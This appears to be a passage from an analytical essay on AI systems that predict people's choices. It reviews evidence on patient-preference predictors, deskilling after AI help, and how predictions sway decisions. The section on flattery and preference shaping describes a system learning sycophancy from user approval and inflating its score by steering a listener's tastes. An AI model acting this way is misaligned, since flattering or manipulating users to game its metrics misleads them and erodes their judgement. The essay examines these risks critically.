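Critics also doubt that healthy people know what they will want when they are ill. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked.

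That measure makes wishes look less stable the more interviews a study includes. If patients have a 10 per cent chance of changing their answer between one interview and the next, 10 per cent will have changed it after two interviews and 47 per cent will have changed it at least once after seven. An earlier review, which *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites, found that most patients' wishes stayed the same and about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Murali and colleagues think earlier reviews found more stability because they relied on studies with only two interviews, a short time apart.

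People can also change their minds just by considering more cases. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them, and 9 revised at least one preference over five scenarios. One participant decided that CPR would be too burdensome and sharply lowered the settings for how much pain and cost to accept. Such a change could mean that a person's preferences are unstable, or that they are working out what they want.

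Defenders reply that changing wishes are a problem for relatives and advance directives too. A directive may be years old, while a P4 could use the patient's messages from the past few weeks. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers directives or relatives, but newer data won't help if the illness changes what the patient wants.

Some changes also come from better information. Three studies in Murali and colleagues' review linked misunderstanding the prognosis to later changes in preferences, and in one of them, patients who misunderstood it were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A model trained on such patients' choices would learn their mistakes too. Murali and colleagues recommend that doctors prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded long before.

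### Answers nobody can check

If doctors withhold treatment and Omar dies, nobody can ask him whether that was right. If they treat him and he recovers, he may approve because he is glad to be alive, which doesn't show what he would have said beforehand. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes this hindsight bias and concludes that once a patient has lost capacity, there is no true answer to test a prediction against.

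Earp and colleagues accept that certainty is impossible, but say this is true of every method. They propose comparing methods on imagined scenarios, as researchers already do to test relatives' predictions. They also propose studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would use older data to predict what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, afterwards.

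The second test is much better, because the first may favour the software. A model trained on survey answers learns to predict survey answers. Omar's sister may instead be thinking about how he would feel in a real hospital bed, and her answer would count as wrong if he had ticked a different box while healthy. So even if the software clearly did better on questionnaires, there would be some doubt about whether it or his sister could better predict what he would want in hospital.

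### What families and patients want

Some patients may care more about who decides than about which treatment they get. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could say in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. This is an attractive answer to the dispute about respect, because following the patient's choice respects them however accurate the chosen method is, but it doesn't help the many people who never record their wishes.

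Critics also fear that families will find it hard to go against a prediction. A sister told that Omar had a 71 per cent chance of refusing treatment might feel she had to justify disagreeing. Earp and colleagues would make the system optional, unless the patient was known to want it, and keep people responsible for the decision. They think disagreeing with the prediction could help relatives by prompting them to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. It might also add to their distress, and Earp and colleagues agree that researchers need to test this.

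### Why the case is stronger here than for Ruth

Prediction has more to offer patients who cannot speak than people choosing a pension, because the only alternatives for these patients are other people's guesses. A P4 for Omar has to be more accurate than his sister, who is right perhaps two times in three. A system that predicts Ruth's informed choice of pension has to work better than giving her the facts and asking her. Unlike Omar, Ruth can also correct a prediction. If she rejects the predicted 8 per cent, her reasons may reveal a debt that was missing from the system's data.

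Prediction also takes less away from a patient who can't deliberate. If a system chooses for Ruth, she loses the chance to think through her own finances, and its advice may change the preferences it is meant to predict. An unconscious patient isn't deliberating, and the prediction can't change what he wants. A hospital therefore needs to show only that following the prediction would serve his former wishes better than the alternatives, not that it would improve his judgement.

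The bioethicists Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 could also draft an advance directive for someone to approve or edit while they are well. Omar could then correct the model's mistakes, and his sister would have the corrected document.

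## Does receiving a predicted choice make a person wiser?

Unlike an unconscious patient, Ruth will be making decisions for decades. If she follows a system's prediction that she would save 8 per cent when informed, she gets a better pension, but she won't necessarily be any better at judging a mortgage offer next year.

### Taking the system away

To find out whether receiving a predicted choice makes people wiser, researchers have to compare what people do with the system and what they do after it is removed. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes measuring "delayed unaided judgment", which means how well people decide, months later and without the assistant, whether to accept new claims, reject them or withhold judgment.

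An experiment on pensions could randomly divide 900 workers into three groups, who all solve practice cases for a month. One group works alone. Another sees the option that the system predicts each worker would choose if informed. The remaining workers get explanations and find out which of their answers were wrong. Everyone also solves new cases alone, once before the month begins and again three months after it ends. Some invented results show what to look for:

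| Group | Alone, before | During practice | Alone, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| Predicted choices | 50% | 80% | 52% |
| Explanations and feedback | 50% | 65% | 68% |

Workers who see the system's predicted choices score higher during practice than those who work alone, but they learn less. Three months later, they have improved by 2 points, while the workers without help have improved by 8. Without the group that worked alone, nobody would notice that the system had reduced its users' learning by 6 points.

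The cases need right answers, such as which of two otherwise identical funds will cost less over 25 years, because an examiner can't grade Joan's wish to visit her parents as right or wrong. In a last round, workers could use the system again with a few deliberate mistakes added to its answers. Workers who had learned when to trust it would catch more of these mistakes, even if they did no better without the system.

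Most of the existing evidence concerns AI systems that give answers or recommendations, which are the nearest thing to a predicted informed choice.

### Understanding and deference

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who has never been to the town of Larissa, but has a correct opinion about the road there, would guide travellers as well as someone who knew the way. He compares such opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless tied down, and thinks we tie an opinion down by working out why it is true. Ruth should save 8 per cent because her employer matches what she pays in. If the employer stopped, she would know to reconsider only if she had learned that reason along with the number.

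The philosopher Alison Hills made a related argument about moral testimony in 2009. In her example, Eleanor begins to wonder about eating meat, asks a trustworthy friend instead of thinking it through, and accepts the answer that it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she doesn't understand why it is wrong. To understand, Eleanor would need to be able to explain the reasons in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case by herself.

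Hills was writing about morality, and nobody would think less of Ruth for taking a plumber's word about a boiler. Choosing a savings rate falls between these cases. It depends partly on how charges add up, which is a technical matter, and partly on how much comfort to give up now for the sake of old age, which is part of deciding how to live.

Defenders of deference reply that nobody can understand everything, and that knowing whom to trust is part of wisdom. Daphne, the cardiologist, deferred to a junior colleague who knew a patient's history better. To decide whether to trust the system, Ruth could ask about its record, who pays for it, and whether her situation is unusual. The defenders' reply seems right, but deference helps only if people can tell good advice from bad.

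*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people can tell when to follow an AI, using ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference, but not well. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which the person was. People therefore ended up right in roughly 0.34 × 21 + 0.8 × 13 = 17.5 of these 34 cases, but would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI.

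Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a method in which a person and the AI decide separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers worked out how this method would have performed by combining the answers of people who had worked without AI. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI explained its advice, the separate method was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all from a task on which unaided people did little better than chance. The main drawback is that the method needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

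This method still requires everyone to judge each case for themselves, which should keep them in practice, although the datasets can't show whether it does. It is also hard to apply to personal choices. A stranger can't settle a disagreement between Joan and a system about what Joan wants, the way a second dermatologist can help decide whether a mole is cancerous. Joan could still use part of the method by writing down her own choice before she looks at the prediction.

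### After the help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

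Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the unaided group, but similar people in the other group could pass by copying the AI. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone on easy problems beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71 per cent against 77). The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

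How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. These groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so something else about them may explain the difference. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, the test came straight afterwards, and nobody earned more for a right answer, so people may have lost patience more than skill.

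Evidence from other tasks is mixed. The Cosmos Institute cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with AI help scored 48 per cent higher on maths practice but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutoring version of the AI largely removed the harm. It also describes a decision-making task on which AI help left people's later skill unchanged. Management consultants did data-science work better with GPT-4, but afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged true and false news over four weeks. Their unaided accuracy after talking to an AI declined, though tiredness within each session may partly explain this.

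Help can also distort people's view of their own ability. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players who had used an AI had no reliable advantage in later games without it, yet they rated their success in those games more highly than players who had never had help rated theirs. If Ruth overrates her own judgement, she will find it harder to know when to defer. Outside observers can be misled too. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an observer going by earlier scores would have overestimated how well people who had used AI later did alone, and underestimated those who had never asked for help.

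### Endoscopists

Doctors who perform colonoscopies offer evidence from real work over months or years. They use a camera to search the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Three studies compared how often doctors found growths when working without it:

| Doctors | What researchers compared | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
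| 19 experienced, Poland | Before and after AI arrived | 28.4%, then 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | Before AI and after its removal | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | Before AI and after its removal | 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| 6 newly trained, Poland | Training without AI and with it | 30.3%, against 35.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study by Budzyń and colleagues that found the fall among experienced Polish doctors. The study covers 1,443 procedures from the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced AI. A fall of 6 percentage points would be serious for patients, but nobody assigned procedures at random, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of it.

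In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed the Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. With AI, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose to 39.5 per cent. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting point, and the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

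The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The loss might then be temporary, but it could still affect a doctor whose software suddenly fails. The Norwegian study also counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, and three of its inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase.

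*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. It covers the first 1,000 unaided examinations by each of six newly trained doctors. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas more often and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking. Frequent alerts may have taught them to search more carefully. But with only three doctors in each group, one or two unusually careful people could have produced the difference, however many patients they saw.

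### Support that teaches

If the form of help matters, a system might learn which form suits each person. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this at Harvard in trials with 316 and 964 people, reported in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, a program chose among no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and a button that revealed the advice.

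The program learned from the earlier sessions of 142 other people by reinforcement learning, in which software works out which actions lead to the highest reward. The reward was:

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the person gets the current question right, d is 1 if they later get a related question right without help, and each is otherwise 0. Setting λ to 0 trains the program to improve immediate accuracy, and setting λ to 1 trains it to improve learning.

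In both trials, people who used programs trained for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Programs trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy programs did only in the first trial, and only among people who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The second, larger trial found no significant difference in learning between any of the programs. Its participants had fewer practice questions, which may have left them too little time to learn. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports the gains in accuracy but not the weaker results for learning.

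Even the accuracy result is less general than it sounds, because the researchers told the program whether the AI was right on each question. The program could therefore withhold bad advice, which a real system could do only when it recognised its own mistakes.

In the larger trial, people with a low need for cognition learned more when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation than when it gave both, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Evidently, someone can think about a misleading explanation and still find it convincing.

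*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicted what a person would probably choose, then explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, without making their decisions with the AI less accurate.

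That is direct evidence that predicting choices can help improve the chooser. The system used its prediction of D, the choice the person was likely to make, mistakes included, to decide what to explain. A pension adviser could do the same for Ruth by guessing that she thinks a 1 per cent annual charge is trivial, then showing her how much of her money it takes over 25 years. Ruth could then apply what she learned to the next fund she considers.

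Feedback may also affect what people learn from AI advice. Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students either AI advice alone or AI advice followed by feedback on whether they and the AI had been right. They concluded that what students learn depends on the kind of support. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that in the later unaided test, the correct answer to every case that depended on a hidden rule was "positive". A student could therefore score well on those cases by learning the rule or just by saying "positive" more often.

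### Choosing under a prediction

A prediction can affect people's reasoning even if they never see it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested 1,305 people, mostly with a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted the person would take B alone, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The researchers told participants that their choice could no longer change the contents, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking B alone.

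In the first study, 41 per cent of participants took only box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel determined the box's contents. In the second, 42 to 45 per cent did so with the AI and 15 per cent with the wheel. Participants who left box A gave up a quarter of the total in the two boxes if B was full, and all of it if B was empty. In a third study, which used imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

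Naito and Shirado don't call this irrational, since people who treat their own choice as evidence of the prediction have a reason to take B alone. If the AI is right with probability q whichever option someone takes, then by this reasoning taking B alone is worth 3q and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − q). Taking B alone is better only if q is above two-thirds, but in the second study people estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. Those who took B alone didn't rate its accuracy significantly higher than those who took both did. Some individuals may have had enough confidence to justify their choice, but many probably didn't.

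The AI in these experiments made no predictions, and participants received no information about its accuracy. Its reputation alone was enough to influence them. An ordinary pension forecast could have a much weaker effect on savers, though, because it doesn't determine how much money is in the fund.

### Predictions that change their own accuracy

People who do see a prediction may move towards it or away from it. A simple model is:

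choice = (1 − k) × own choice + k × prediction

Suppose Ruth would save 3 per cent on her own, and the system shows her a prediction of 5 per cent. If she moves halfway towards the prediction (k = 0.5), she saves 4 per cent, and the prediction is off by 1 point, instead of 2 if she hadn't seen it. If k is 1, she saves whatever the system predicts, so every prediction she sees comes true. If she resents the prediction and moves away from it (k = −0.5), she saves 2 per cent and the error grows to 3 points. When the choice is between two funds, someone who always does the opposite makes every displayed prediction false, although a prediction in a sealed envelope could still be right.

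Naito and Shirado's last study shows how an AI can build up a record of success without any skill. In five rounds of the box game, the AI always predicted the same choice for a given person, yet its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. The rise came from the group it always predicted would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for this group, and more of them learned to take both. That is mostly a sensible response to an empty box, but someone who saw only the scores might think the AI was getting to know people. Even in the last round, 31 per cent of this group took only B, twice the share in the second study's random condition.

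A prediction that turns out false can be more useful than one that comes true. If a system forecasts that Ruth will run out of money at 75, she may save more and not run out. The forecast would have helped her, but scoring the system on whether its forecasts come true would count it as an error.

### Flattery and preference shaping

Scoring a system on how often people agree with it can also teach it to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Ruth may most readily accept the 3 per cent she already had in mind, so a system that learns from her approval could learn to tell her that 3 per cent is a thoughtful choice. Her choice error would still be 5 points, even though she would feel understood.

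A system can also raise its score by making people easier to predict. Suppose a listener divides her time evenly between jazz and folk. A music service that always predicts jazz is right half the time. If it plays her so much jazz that she starts choosing it nine times in ten, it will be right 90 per cent of the time without having learned anything about her. Some of the change may come from her discovering that she loves jazz, but the score would rise by the same amount if she hadn't.

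Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences. They cite research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. People with weak or uncertain preferences are also the most likely to ask for advice. If Joan accepts a recommendation while she is still unsure, her later satisfaction may come partly from having accepted it.

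Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how preferences change over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and keep some protection from manipulation. They don't want to forbid influence on preferences, since schools try to teach fairness and doctors try to reduce the desire to smoke. Their framework is untested. Someone must also decide which changes count as growth, and it shouldn't be a company that profits from them.

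### The Hayekian objection

The Cosmos Institute thinks choice engines would do harm even if they flattered nobody. Friedrich Hayek valued markets partly because they use knowledge scattered among many people. Sunstein suggests that an AI might gather such knowledge better. The institute replies that much of it doesn't exist until people choose, live with the results and adjust. Omar finds out whether he can manage on 94 per cent of his salary by trying it for a few months. If he and everyone like him had followed an engine from their first job, its records would show what people do when it advises them, but little of what they would have discovered without it.

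The institute cites a similar idea from Mill, who wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. It describes a ratchet in which, as the engine performs better, deferring to it becomes more reasonable and people get less practice at judging for themselves. After ten years, Ruth could still reject the engine's advice, but she might no longer have the judgement to know when she should.

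Defenders of choice engines reply that people still make the final decision and save attention, which is scarce. Someone who spends an hour comparing the fees of forty funds can't spend that hour with their parents or thinking about what they want from retirement. Choosing a car once in ten years also doesn't give anyone much practice. This reply works well for technical choices that come up rarely, but it is less convincing when people find out what they want by choosing, as they often do with work, friends and how they spend their days.

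The value of having the final say depends on whether people use it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people used it too often, rejecting about two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. The Cosmos Institute also expects people with weaker habits of deliberation to defer to AI the most, but in the sessions used to train the Harvard program, people with a low need for cognition pressed the button for AI advice only 21 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the others. These were short experiments on unfamiliar tasks, so they can't rule out a slow loss of judgement over ten years, but they don't show people deferring to AI immediately.

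An engine could also give no recommendation on a random share of low-stakes choices, such as phone contracts. People would keep some practice at deciding, and the engine would keep collecting choices it hadn't influenced. Some people would end up with a slightly worse contract, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.
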